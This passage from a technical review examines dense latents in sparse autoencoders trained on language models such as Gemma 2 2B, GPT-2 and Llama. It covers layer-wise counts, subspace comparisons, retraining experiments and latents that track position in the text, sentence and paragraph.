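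Even in the dictionaries with the highest L0, fewer than 0.06% of latents, or at most 78 out of 131,000, had a density above 0.1. These few latents can still account for a large share of firings. If 78 latents had an average density of 0.2, about 16 of them would fire on an average token, in dictionaries whose L0 was below 100.

The percentage also depends on how large the dictionary is. Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents of one type in the 16,384-latent dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and put these at 20% of all its dense latents. The total must be about 105, or 0.6% of the dictionary. This share is more than ten times the limit in Gemma 2 9B, but the number of latents is only about a third higher. If a model has a fixed set of dense directions, a larger dictionary may well represent them with a similar number of latents and use the rest for rarer features. The number of dense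 latents is then more informative than their share. (The layers are hard to compare in any case. Layer 25 is the last in Gemma 2 2B, whereas the highest layer in the other study was layer 31 of 42.)

### From the first layer to the last

Sun and colleagues counted dense latents in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B (numbered 0 to 25), using thresholds of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The shares of latents above 0.05 and 0.1 jump at some points in layers 0 to 4, but the shares above 0.2 and 0.3 don't. All four shares change very little from layer 5 to layer 23, then rise in the last two layers.

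The early jumps come mostly from latents related to word class. Sun and colleagues attribute them to variability in dictionary training rather than to a real difference in what these layers represent. This is plausible, since a small change in a latent's firing threshold could move its density from 0.09 to 0.11. But it is hard to check with only one dictionary size and one sparsity level per layer, and a latent can track word class even if its density varies between training runs. The rise at the end is harder to explain as a threshold effect because it appears in all the counts. It comes just before the unembedding matrix turns the residual vector into scores for the next token, and many of the dense latents there are related to the model's output.

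Similar counts in two layers don't mean that the dense latents represent the same thing. To test this, Sun and colleagues compared the subspaces that the dense latents span, using principal angles. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle that remains when both new directions have to be perpendicular to the earlier ones in their own subspaces, and so on. A floor and a wall, for example, have a line in common and otherwise meet at a right angle, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the angles $\theta_i$ follow from

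$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i\!\left(Q_A^{\top} Q_B\right)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value, a measure of how far the matrix stretches vectors in a given direction. The comparison depends only on the subspaces, so it doesn't matter if a dictionary's latents are slanted.

Sun and colleagues calculated the median angle for every pair of layers, using latents with density above 0.2. Layers 0 to 4 share a dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 share a different one, and the last few layers differ sharply from all earlier layers. Dense latents broadly track position and word class in the early group and topic in the middle group. With a density threshold of 0.1, the same groups appear but overlap less.

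The stable middle subspace is good evidence that the activations contain a dense signal. Each layer's dictionary is trained separately, and there's no obvious reason they would all learn the same dense directions otherwise, unless a shared initialisation caused it. The stability is much weaker evidence that the model uses the signal, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. A direction could persist from layer 10 to layer 22 without any layer in between reading it.

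As a control, Sun and colleagues picked 100 random non-dense latents per layer and found median angles near 90° between all layers. This rules out that any large group of latents would overlap as much as the dense ones. But it can't show that dense features persist across layers more than sparse ones do. Even if every latent in one layer had an exact counterpart in the other, two random samples of 100 from 16,384 latents would contain fewer than one matching pair on average, so the samples would be nearly perpendicular whether or not sparse features persist.

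### The same latent in a different corpus

These counts also depend on the languages in the corpus. If it mixes several, the density of a latent is

$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ and $p_k$ is the latent's density on those tokens. Take a latent that fires on 40% of Thai tokens and on 0.1% of all others. It is very dense in a Thai corpus. In an equal mixture of 15 languages its density is about 0.028, and in a corpus with 1% Thai it is about 0.005, which is quite ordinary.

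Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, measured the density of latents in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B separately for 15 languages. They used TopK dictionaries with $k=32$, trained on the outputs of the model's MLPs, not on its residual stream. Of about two million latents across all layers, 540 fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one language, and were less than half as dense in each of the other 14.

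The model seems to use these language-specific latents. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the latents for one language, the model became worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on other languages. The latents were about as interpretable as ordinary ones by an automated measure, with a median accuracy of about 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5.

This makes measurements on English text harder to interpret. A latent that responds to English in general will fire on a large share of tokens in an English corpus, and English examples alone don't show what switches it off. For one English latent in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the automated explanation was a long list of conversational fragments, filler words, pronouns and prepositions. Some of the dense latents that seem uninterpretable in other models could be of this type, with a simple meaning that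 only becomes clear in a more varied corpus.

Andrylie and colleagues also looked for latents shared by several languages. Those shared by 9 to 15 languages are the most likely to be dense in almost any corpus, and they were concentrated in the early to middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, dense latents are instead most numerous at the very end of the model. The two results come from different models and also from different sites, since Andrylie and colleagues studied MLP outputs, which contain only what one layer adds, rather than the residual stream.

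## Retraining experiments: what makes dense latents appear or vanish

Every trained dictionary reflects both the activations and the training procedure, so researchers can't tell from a count of dense latents which of the two produced the latents. To find out, they change one and train again.

### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues changed the activations. They trained a TopK dictionary on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using the residual vectors from a billion tokens of web text, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then set the part of every residual vector that lies in this subspace to zero. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, this replaces each vector $x$ with

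$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace as it was. Finally, they trained a new dictionary from scratch on the altered vectors. For comparison, they went back to the original activations, removed the span of an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third dictionary. They ran the whole procedure with 16,384 latents and again with 32,768.

At both sizes, the dictionary trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original. The one trained without the non-dense directions did not show this drop. In the earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, no new dense latents formed after the dense subspace was removed.

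If training produced dense latents whatever the data, the new dictionary should have formed about as many in the directions that were left. There was plenty of room for them, since Gemma 2 2B's residual vectors have 2,304 dimensions. The comparison dictionary shows that losing some directions doesn't by itself prevent dense latents. Those at layer 25 must therefore depend on something specific in the activations. (A training penalty on density also makes dense latents vanish, but it leaves the activations alone and so can't show this.)

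The result is weaker evidence against the suspicion, which Sun and colleagues share, that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of rare features. Suppose a thousand rare features each have a small positive component along the same direction. A latent along that direction could fire often because it responds to whichever of them is present. Removing the direction removes that component from all thousand features, so the dense latent disappears even though the model never had a dense feature there. The experiment does count against mixtures that could form just as well in any other direction.

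### Is it only the variance?

A more general objection is that removing high-variance directions might be expected to remove dense latents regardless of what those directions mean. Suppose a quantity is normally distributed around zero, and a latent fires when the quantity exceeds 1. The latent's density is above 0.1 whenever the standard deviation is above about 0.78. Any direction that varies this much on ordinary tokens will produce a dense latent, and deleting the direction will remove the latent. The experiment's comparison matched the number of latents but not the variance, and the non-dense directions probably had much less variance.

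But large variance doesn't always produce dense latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few residual coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance, but only 3% without the first token of each text. The latents that reconstruct this component fire almost only on that first token, so in texts of 1,024 tokens their density would be about 0.001. Deleting the component would therefore remove hardly any dense latents, even though it would remove nearly all the variance.

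The important factor is how much activations vary along a direction on ordinary tokens. This narrows the objection, but it also means the experiment can establish only that activations vary often and substantially along these particular directions. A better control would delete non-dense directions that carry as much variance as the dense subspace.

The experiment does not test whether the language model uses the signal. Sun and colleagues altered the vectors that they gave to the dictionary, but Gemma never had to predict text without the dense subspace. The experiment also does not show that each latent corresponds to a distinct unit in the model. Any other set of latents with the same span has the same $QQ^{\top}$, so it would produce the same altered vectors and the same results.

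The dense subspace of Gemma's middle layers differs from the one at layer 25, so retraining experiments in the two places would be separate tests.

### Do dense latents go away with more training?

Sun and colleagues tracked the number of latents with density above 0.1 while training the dictionaries for this experiment. The count stabilized within about 100,000 steps, which suggests that dense latents are not leftovers from an early stage that a longer run would break up into sparser ones.

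This rules out the simplest version of the idea, but a stable count is weak evidence against artifacts in general, because training can also settle on a bad solution. *Sparse but Wrong* gives an example using synthetic data with a correct L0 of 11. A dictionary whose L0 started at 2 and rose gradually to 11 over 25,000 steps still had many wrong latents after another 5,000 steps at 11. A dictionary that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the correct latents.

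### Different random starting points

Another way to separate the effects of the data from those of the training procedure is to train dictionaries on the same activations, changing only the random initialization. The workshop paper reports that these dictionaries share a dense subspace but not the individual dense latents.

Most latents change between training runs, which makes the instability of individual dense latents less surprising. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that dictionaries with different random initializations shared only 30% of their latents. TopK dictionaries depended more on the initialization than ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, even at similar sparsity.

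The recurrence of the dense subspace is more informative, although subspaces spanned by other latents can recur too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as reappearing if another dictionary had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. Latents that reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs still spanned much the same subspace from run to run. However, the effective rank of these unstable latents was roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and two subspaces that large overlap a good deal by chance. Chance overlap is much smaller for a dense subspace of a hundred directions in a space of 2,304, because a random direction would have only about 4% of its squared length inside it.

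In the GPT-2 study, the unstable latents also fired less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for latents that reappeared in at least 95% of runs. This is compatible with the workshop paper, in which the most frequent latents are unstable, because an average over thousands of latents can be low even if a few dozen are very dense. Based on the study's figures, there were at most about 4,300 unstable latents, which together would fire nearly eight times per token. That total could include dozens of latents with a density above 0.1.

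Delisle and Tan show how a perfectly real direction can end up with different latents in each run. Suppose the activations contain a positive signal of size $s$ along a direction $v$. One latent along $v$ can reconstruct it, but so can two latents that lean away from $v$ by an angle $\theta$ on opposite sides:

$$s\,v = \frac{s}{2\cos\theta}\,d_1 + \frac{s}{2\cos\theta}\,d_2, \qquad d_{1,2} = v\cos\theta \pm w\sin\theta$$

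Here $w$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $v$, and the parts of the two latents along $w$ cancel. There are infinitely many choices of $w$, and the TopK objective favors neither the pair nor the single latent as long as the second latent doesn't displace a more useful one. An L1 penalty favors the single latent, because the slanted pair needs a total activation of $s/\cos\theta$, which at 60 degrees is twice what the single latent needs.

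In the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, between 38 and 106 latents per dictionary shared the work of reconstructing the first principal component in this way, and at most 2.6% of them had a match in another run. This distorted rankings of latents by importance, defined as how much worse the language model predicts text when one latent is missing from the reconstruction. In GPT-2, 6.4% of the 50 most important latents recurred. Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised this to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or in the reconstruction of everything outside the first component.

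They also removed the first principal component before training and added it back to the finished reconstruction. Sun and colleagues did the same with the dense subspace. In the affected models, the share of top latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The component was a real direction, but the particular latents that described it depended on the initialization.

Gemma 2 2B was largely an exception. In its middle layer, two latents pointed strongly along the first component and recurred in every run. They may well be the kind of opposite pair that Sun and colleagues found there. At least some latents on a high-variance direction are therefore stable in Gemma 2 2B, the source of most of the evidence on dense latents.

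Latents that are stable across runs aren't necessarily the right ones. For two quantities spread uniformly on both sides of zero, an L1 penalty is lower when the dictionary's axes are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of those quantities. With such a penalty, separate runs could all learn the same wrong axes.

### Dense latents from a badly placed bias

Some dense latents seem to depend on how training begins. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained one dictionary for each of GPT-2's twelve layers, with about 25,000 latents and an L1 penalty. Earlier attempts produced dense, seemingly uninterpretable latents that made the summary statistics look deceptively good. Starting the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations seemed to help avoid them. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to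 all the sampled vectors, so it is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. Starting at the mean may have worked just as well.

A likely reason is that a latent can substitute for the bias. If the activations have a large average and the bias starts at zero, the dictionary has to add that average to every reconstruction, and a latent pointing in the direction of the average can supply it by firing on every input. Once it does, the reconstruction error no longer pushes the bias towards the average. An L1 penalty still pushes it a little, because moving the constant into the bias would let the latent fire less strongly. TopK training has no L1 penalty, so it doesn't push the bias in this way.

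A latent of this kind would be an artifact because it uses a unit to represent something that doesn't vary between tokens. It would still pass the subspace test, because setting a direction to zero removes both its average and its variation. The retrained dictionary would have no constant to represent there, so the dense latent would vanish just as a meaningful one would. Replacing each removed component with its average value would distinguish the two, because only a latent that represented the average could then return.

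The opposite pairs make this explanation unlikely for most dense latents, because a constant has only one sign and so doesn't need a second latent for the opposite direction. Unpaired latents that fire on nearly every token are the best candidates for misplaced constants.

Bloom's evidence is also informal. The new dictionaries differed from the earlier ones in several ways at once, including a gradual increase in the learning rate and a method for reviving dead latents (ones that never fire) that turned out to have a bug. Bloom called latents dense if they fired on more than 1% or 10% of tokens. He thought a few dense latents were probably fine, such as one for tokens that begin with a space.

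### Too little sparsity, or too much

Bloom also observed that a weaker sparsity penalty leaves fewer latents dead but encourages dense ones. Gao and colleagues point out that if sparsity is so weak that $k$ approaches the number of dimensions in the residual stream, a dictionary can learn the $k$ directions that explain the most variance and use them for every input. Dictionaries for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, began to show many dense latents at around $k=256$, and especially at $k=512$. At these values the latents were less interpretable, and adding more of them improved reconstruction much less.

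These latents are dense because the training settings leave the dictionary barely sparse. This can't explain the dense latents in most published dictionaries, which are much sparser. *Sparse but Wrong* surveys public dictionaries for a range of models and finds that most have an L0 below 100. In Gemma 2 2B, an L0 of 100 is less than 5% of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions.

*Sparse but Wrong* argues that this L0 is too low and that low values themselves harm the dictionary. Its smallest experiment uses five synthetic features along perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each is active on 40% of samples, so the correct L0 is 2. One feature, $f_0$, tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. The experiment uses BatchTopK dictionaries, which keep the largest scores across a whole batch of samples and so allow a fractional L0.

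With an L0 of 2, the dictionary learned all five features exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from the correct solution even though training started there. The latents for the other four features each took on some of $f_0$ when it tended to occur with those features, and a negative amount of it when it tended to be absent in their presence.

This mixing lowers the reconstruction error. For example, if the dictionary can use only one latent on samples that contain $f_1$, and $f_0$ is also present with size 1 on 60% of them, leaving out $f_0$ gives an average squared error of 0.6. Adding 0.6 of $f_0$ to the latent for $f_1$ reduces this to 0.24, because 0.6 is the average size of $f_0$ on these samples. In a larger experiment with 50 features and a correct L0 of 11, a dictionary trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary built from the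 true features at the same L0.

All five features in the small experiment are dense by the usual threshold of 0.1, as are about 41 of the 50 in the larger one. Dictionaries with the right L0 still recovered them, so density alone doesn't stop a dictionary from finding the right axes. But the synthetic features are still absent from most samples, and training for sparsity can use those absences to find the axes. A quantity that has a value at every token is never absent, so sparsity can't help find its axis in the same way.

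When L0 was too low, all latents got worse, especially those for frequent features. If the same holds in language models, a real dense feature could easily end up as a muddled latent that nobody can interpret. That latent would be wrong in detail, but it wouldn't be a mere artifact because it would still reflect a dense signal.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so evidence from language models has to be indirect. The paper measures how strongly typical activations project onto decoder directions that should be irrelevant to them. These projections are large when a dictionary's latents mix many features. In BatchTopK dictionaries for one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Identifying labelled properties of a text from a few latents also worked best near that L0. The measure has a clear minimum for the Llama layer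 but stays nearly flat at higher L0 for the Gemma layer, so the correct L0 for Gemma is harder to determine.

This supports the claim that many dictionaries mix features, but the paper doesn't count dense latents. A useful follow-up would train dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B at L0 values of 50 and 200 and compare their dense latents. An L0 of 200 is about 9% of the model's dimensions, far below the one-third at which the GPT-2 dictionaries began to have many dense latents. If the same dense subspace appeared at both values and its latents became easier to interpret at 200, low L0 would explain why the latents are hard to interpret, but not why they are dense.

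A single L0 value may not suit all latents. At an L0 of 750, some latents in a Gemma dictionary seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

### A control that is still missing

None of these experiments uses a language model with random weights. A dictionary trained on such a model would show how many dense latents appear when there is no learned computation to represent.

The dictionaries for such a test exist. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries with $k=32$ on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the latents from random models had automated interpretability scores close to those from trained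 ones. But Heap and colleagues don't report how many latents were dense, and no published study appears to have counted them.

Their other measurements give only a hint. In the random models, a latent's strongest activations tended to come from one or a few words, and most words are too rare to make such a latent dense. But this pattern describes typical latents and may not hold for dense ones, which are outliers.

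A model with random weights could plausibly produce dense latents too. Its attention blocks still mix each token with the ones before it. If a block roughly averages them, the result will fluctuate less as the text gets longer and drift slowly as the vocabulary changes between passages. A dictionary might then learn dense latents for position or topic from an untrained model. A trained model could still use such a signal, but finding it in the activations would no longer be evidence that training had put it there.

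## Latents that track position in the text, paragraph and sentence

Some of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B track how far a token is from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. GPT-2 provides a different kind of evidence about position latents because it receives the position in the text as part of its input, while Gemma has to compute it. Both models have to compute the position in a sentence.

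### How position gets into the residual stream

GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions, and a dictionary trained at the start of the residual stream has to reconstruct this vector along with the token's embedding.

Most newer models, including Gemma, Pythia, Llama 3 and Qwen3, use rotary encoding instead, which acts only inside the attention blocks. An attention head compares a query vector, computed from the current token, with a key vector from each token it can attend to, and gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. Rotary encoding splits both vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query $q$ at position $t$ and a key $k$ at position $s$, *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) gives a score equivalent to

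$$\sum_{c} \left[R(t\theta_c)\,q_c\right]^{\top}\left[R(s\theta_c)\,k_c\right] = \sum_{c} q_c^{\top}\,R\big((s-t)\theta_c\big)\,k_c$$

where $R(\phi)$ is a rotation by the angle $\phi$ and $\theta_c$ sets how fast pair $c$ turns. Moving both tokens ten places to the right doesn't change the score, because it depends only on the distance between them.

Rotary encoding adds nothing directly to the residual stream. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) compared copies of the same input at positions 2,048 tokens apart and found that their queries were identical before the rotation. Differences appeared after the rotation and grew from layer to layer.

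Since the rotations encode only distances, a model needs a fixed point to work out absolute position. In image models with rotary encoding, that point is the edge of the image, according to *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026). In language models, the point is the start of the text, because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If we count positions from 0, the token at position $i$ can attend to $i+1$ tokens, and its attention weights must add up to 1.

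Suppose a head gives all of them equal weight. If the first token contributes the vector $v_0$ and the others contribute $\bar v$ on average, the head's output is on average

$$\frac{v_0 + i\,\bar v}{i+1} \;=\; \bar v + \frac{v_0-\bar v}{i+1}$$

The head thus writes a signal along the direction $v_0-\bar v$ that shrinks through the text. Its size is 0.1 at position 9, 0.01 at position 99 and 0.001 at position 999, so it separates early positions well but late ones badly.

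Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found a similar profile in real models. They measured how much of the variation in attention scores absolute position explains beyond what relative distance explains. In Llama 3.2 3B this was about 30% for the first five positions and less than 1% after position 100. Removing the causal mask reduced the average signal by 65% to 91% in the three models they tested. They attribute the remainder to position information in the residual stream, some of which comes from the first token.

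Encoder models, which have no causal mask, provide a useful comparison. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) trained linear probes, a type of regression, to predict position from the activations of several versions of one encoder. With an absolute position encoding, the probes explained at least 97% of the variance in position in the first three layers. With rotary encoding, they never explained more than 32%.

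To track position within a sentence or line, a model needs a reference point that changes with each new sentence or line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters since the last line break. Several attention heads in the first layer attend only to that line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. Each head switches at a different distance, and the sum of their outputs indicates how long the line is so far. Heads that attend to full stops could presumably track position in a sentence in the same way.

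### Position latents at the bottom of GPT-2

The bottom of GPT-2's residual stream is unusual because we can list every vector a dictionary might receive there. Each one is the sum $t_a + p_n$ of a token vector and a position vector. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so texts of up to 128 tokens allow about 6.4 million combinations, few enough to run all of them through a dictionary.

Bloom's dictionary for this layer was trained on texts of exactly that length. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, its entry on a website for browsing dictionaries, lists 24,576 latents and a ReLU encoder. To find the positional ones, we can give each latent $i$ a position score:

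$$P_i = \max_{n}\; \frac{1}{V}\sum_{a=1}^{V} f_i(t_a + p_n)$$

This score averages the latent's activation over all $V = 50{,}257$ tokens at each position $n$, then takes the highest average. A latent with an activation of 5 for every token at position 40 scores 5, while one with an activation of 5 for only one token, at every position, scores about 0.0001.

The scores drop off steeply, and only about 50 latents, or 0.2% of the dictionary, are clearly positional. Their activations hardly vary with the token. Nearly all other latents depend on the token but not on its position. This clean separation is expected here because the token and position vectors are just added, whereas attention mixes position with content in later layers.

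Each positional latent fires on a short range of positions, and together the ranges cover all 128 positions. Before the ReLU, a positional latent's score roughly follows a sine wave along the text, but only one peak rises above zero, so the ReLU leaves a single bump. The first few positions have latents of their own, sometimes several each, and these fire more strongly than the latents that later positions share.

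There are fewer positional latents than positions because neighbouring positions have very similar vectors. An encoder direction that gives a high score to position 90 gives nearly the same score to position 91, so two separate latents would tend to fire together and add to the sparsity penalty. One shared latent reconstructs both positions with little error. At the start of the text, the position vectors are further apart, and separate latents reduce the reconstruction error enough to justify any added sparsity penalty.

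Most of these latents are probably not dense, since a bump would have to cover 13 of the 128 positions to exceed the 0.1 threshold.

The signal also persists above the bottom layer. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* examined TopK dictionaries for all twelve layers of GPT-2 small and averaged the latents' activations at each position. In most layers, this average rose and fell twice over 1,024 tokens, and in layers 1 to 3 it did so four times. GPT-2's position vectors form a helix, which would produce such waves. Zeroing or shuffling these vectors removed the waves. This is good evidence that the vectors caused them, although both changes had wider effects and also made GPT-2's predictions worse.

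### What fails beyond the training length

GPT-2's context window is 1,024 tokens, but Bloom's dictionary was trained on only the first 128 positions. On later positions, its reconstruction error is worse than that of a random vector of similar length, for two reasons.

The dictionary has no latents for the later position vectors. Its position latents follow waves that can rise above zero again after position 127, so latents for early positions fire late in the text. The dictionary then adds the wrong position to its reconstruction and leaves out the right one.

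Latents for tokens go wrong too. The score of a latent with encoder direction $e$ and bias $b$ is

$$e\cdot t_a + e\cdot p_n + b$$

Training adjusted $e$ and $b$ so that the middle term did little harm at the first 128 positions, but nothing in training did the same for later positions. At those later positions, the middle term can push a latent above zero on an unrelated token. For example, one latent should fire on arrows such as "->", but late in a text it also fires on the word fragment "leep".

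The layer-0 dictionary is therefore mixed evidence on whether these latents are artifacts. GPT-2 adds the position vectors, so the signal is present in the model. But the set of latents depends on the training texts as well as the model, and a dictionary trained on longer texts would have to divide the positions differently.

The failure may not extend far beyond this case. Dictionaries for Pythia, which uses rotary encoding, don't seem to have the same problem. In GPT-2's higher layers, residual vectors are roughly ten times as large as in the lowest layers, so unfamiliar position vectors make up much less of the input. Errors on long texts in those higher layers probably have other causes as well.

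### Text, paragraph and sentence position in Gemma 2 2B

In higher layers it is impossible to list every input, but researchers can estimate the positional part of a residual vector by averaging over many texts. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) does this by splitting the vector at position $n$ into three parts,

$$h_n = u + m_n + c_n$$

where $u + m_n$ is the average vector at position $n$ over all texts, $u$ is the average of these over all positions, and $c_n$ is whatever depends on the particular text.

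Sun and colleagues used a simpler test that also works for sentences and paragraphs. They ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through Gemma 2 2B and projected every residual vector onto the decoder direction of each dense latent. They compared each projection with the token's distance from the start of the text, the last newline and the last full stop.

Sun and colleagues compared the projection with each distance using Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which ranks the values in each list and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if the projection always rises with distance, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no steady trend. The relationship needn't be a straight line, so a signal like the $1/(i+1)$ in the example above would give −1. They counted a latent as a position latent if $\rho$ was above 0.4 or below −0.4 for at least one of the three distances.

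They used the projection and not the latent's activation because they suspected that the direction encodes position even on tokens where the latent doesn't fire. Their result is therefore about directions in the residual stream. Using the projection also gives the two latents of an opposite pair correlations of nearly equal size and opposite sign, so a single direction can add two position latents to the count.

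Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent before layer 10, while latents that track position in the text appear throughout the model. In plots of the correlations, each type stands out as a group of outliers, which supports the cutoff of 0.4. But a correlation of 0.4 is only moderate and accounts for 16% of the variance in the ranks, so a latent can pass the test even if most of its variation has other causes.

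Sun and colleagues show three examples from layer 5. Latent 4341 responds to the beginnings of sentences and latent 8680 to the beginnings of paragraphs, while latent 697 tracks position in the text. Latent 4341 also responds strongly to topic sentences, which state what a paragraph is about, so it doesn't seem to track position alone.

They also tested whether the paragraph latents just measure the distance from the last newline character. When they inserted extra newlines for formatting only, latent 8680 did not react. They conclude that this direction tracks real paragraph breaks, and that newlines are only a proxy for them. The result rules out the simplest explanation, although the evidence they show is an example, not a statistic over many texts. It is still unclear how the model recognises a paragraph, but it may use changes of subject.

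Sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart because a paragraph usually begins right after a full stop, so the distances from the last newline and the last full stop are nearly the same throughout its first sentence. Latents that correlate with one distance therefore tend to correlate with the other. Sun and colleagues counted latents that passed both tests as sentence latents, but they suggest that some of these may be mixtures of the two quantities.

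A correlation with position isn't enough to show that a latent tracks position, because other quantities also change with position. Language models tend to predict better the more text they have seen, so a latent that tracks the model's uncertainty will correlate with distance from the start of the text. The beginning of a sentence has its own typical words and grammar, so a latent that responds to those can correlate with position in the sentence.

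The test would also miss the kind of latent found at the bottom of GPT-2. A latent that is on for only the same tenth of every text passes if that is the first tenth, because $\rho$ is about −0.52. It fails if the tenth is centred a quarter of the way through the text, where $\rho$ is −0.29. If the tenth is in the exact middle, $\rho$ is zero, even though the latent depends only on position. Sun and colleagues also tested only dense latents, so the results don't show how many sparser latents in Gemma track position.

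### Two ways to encode one variable

A dictionary can represent position with many local latents, each covering a short range, or with a single direction along which the activation changes steadily. The layer-0 dictionary uses the first method, and the latents that Sun and colleagues found fit the second.

Suppose a model counts from 1 to 100, all counts are equally common, and the model places them evenly along a half circle of radius 1. A dictionary can reconstruct the horizontal coordinate with one latent that points along the half circle's diameter, or with a pair that points in opposite directions along it, while the decoder bias supplies the average height. Alternatively, the dictionary can use ten latents that point at different parts of the curve, with thresholds set so that each fires on ten counts. Both methods can have the same L0.

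| Encoding | Latents | L0 | Density of each latent | Mean squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single latent with an offset | 1 | 1 | about 1 | 0.095 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| Ten local latents | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |

All three add one firing per token, so an L0 penalty doesn't distinguish between them. The single direction doesn't capture the curve and leaves 16% of the variance unexplained. The local latents reconstruct the curve much better but take up ten dictionary entries. They also blur nearby counts, because each latent's activation stays almost the same over its range. If neighbouring ranges overlap so that two latents are active at a time, the dictionary can interpolate between them, but their contribution to L0 rises to 2 and each latent's density rises to 0.2.

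The better encoding depends on the shape of the model's representation. If the counts lie on a straight line, a single direction reconstructs them perfectly, and ReLU or JumpReLU latents can't divide the line into separate ranges. The more the representation curves, the more a dictionary gains from latents that each cover one range of counts.

A linear probe is a poor way to determine this shape because it can fit well even when the counts don't lie on a line. On the half circle, a probe would explain 98.6% of the variance in the count. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the number of characters since the last line break. But the average activations for the 150 possible counts formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of the curve's variance.

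They give two reasons why a model would bend the line. First, a curve in several dimensions can separate 150 counts using vectors of similar length, while a single direction would require making some vectors very long or placing neighbouring counts very close together. Second, a model can rotate a curve, which Claude uses to detect the end of a line of text. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up with the curve for the line width, producing a high attention score when the line is nearly full.

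Their 10-million-latent dictionary represented this curve with ten local latents, which covered wider ranges at higher counts. About two were active at a time, which implies an average density of about 0.2 on the line-wrapped text used in the experiment. Local latents can therefore be dense too if there are few of them. Their density could be quite different on ordinary prose without regular line breaks.

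T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar latents in public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2. It ranked latents by how much their average activation varied with the number of characters since the last line break, rather than looking for a steady trend. Some of the top latents had hill-shaped responses; one in Gemma 2 9B peaked near character 69. In each model, the peaks of the top 20 latents covered almost the whole 150-character line.

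Gemma 2 2B may therefore have local latents for sentence and paragraph position alongside the steady ones. The existing results don't show whether it does, because the two studies used different models, measured different distances and used tests suited to different encodings. Repeating the ranking by variance on the 2B model, with distances from full stops and without a density threshold, would help.

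Local latents can also be hard to interpret. A researcher who sees one in isolation may not realise that it belongs to a family, and T-Tech found that automated descriptions often only partly matched the latents' behaviour. A single dense direction is hard to interpret because the information lies in how strongly the latent fires. A list of passages on which it is active reveals little if it is active on half of all tokens.

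### Position neurons

Researchers found neurons that track position before they looked for such latents in dictionaries. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied individual MLP neurons in GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points. They compared neurons over 100 million tokens and found that 1% to 5% had a close counterpart in the other models. Some of these shared neurons responded to a token's position in the text, largely regardless of which token it was.

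To find neurons that track position, they calculated the mutual information between each neuron's activation and the position, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Unlike a rank correlation, mutual information also detects activations that rise and fall as the position increases. The neurons they found showed a variety of patterns, and most were in layers 0 to 2.

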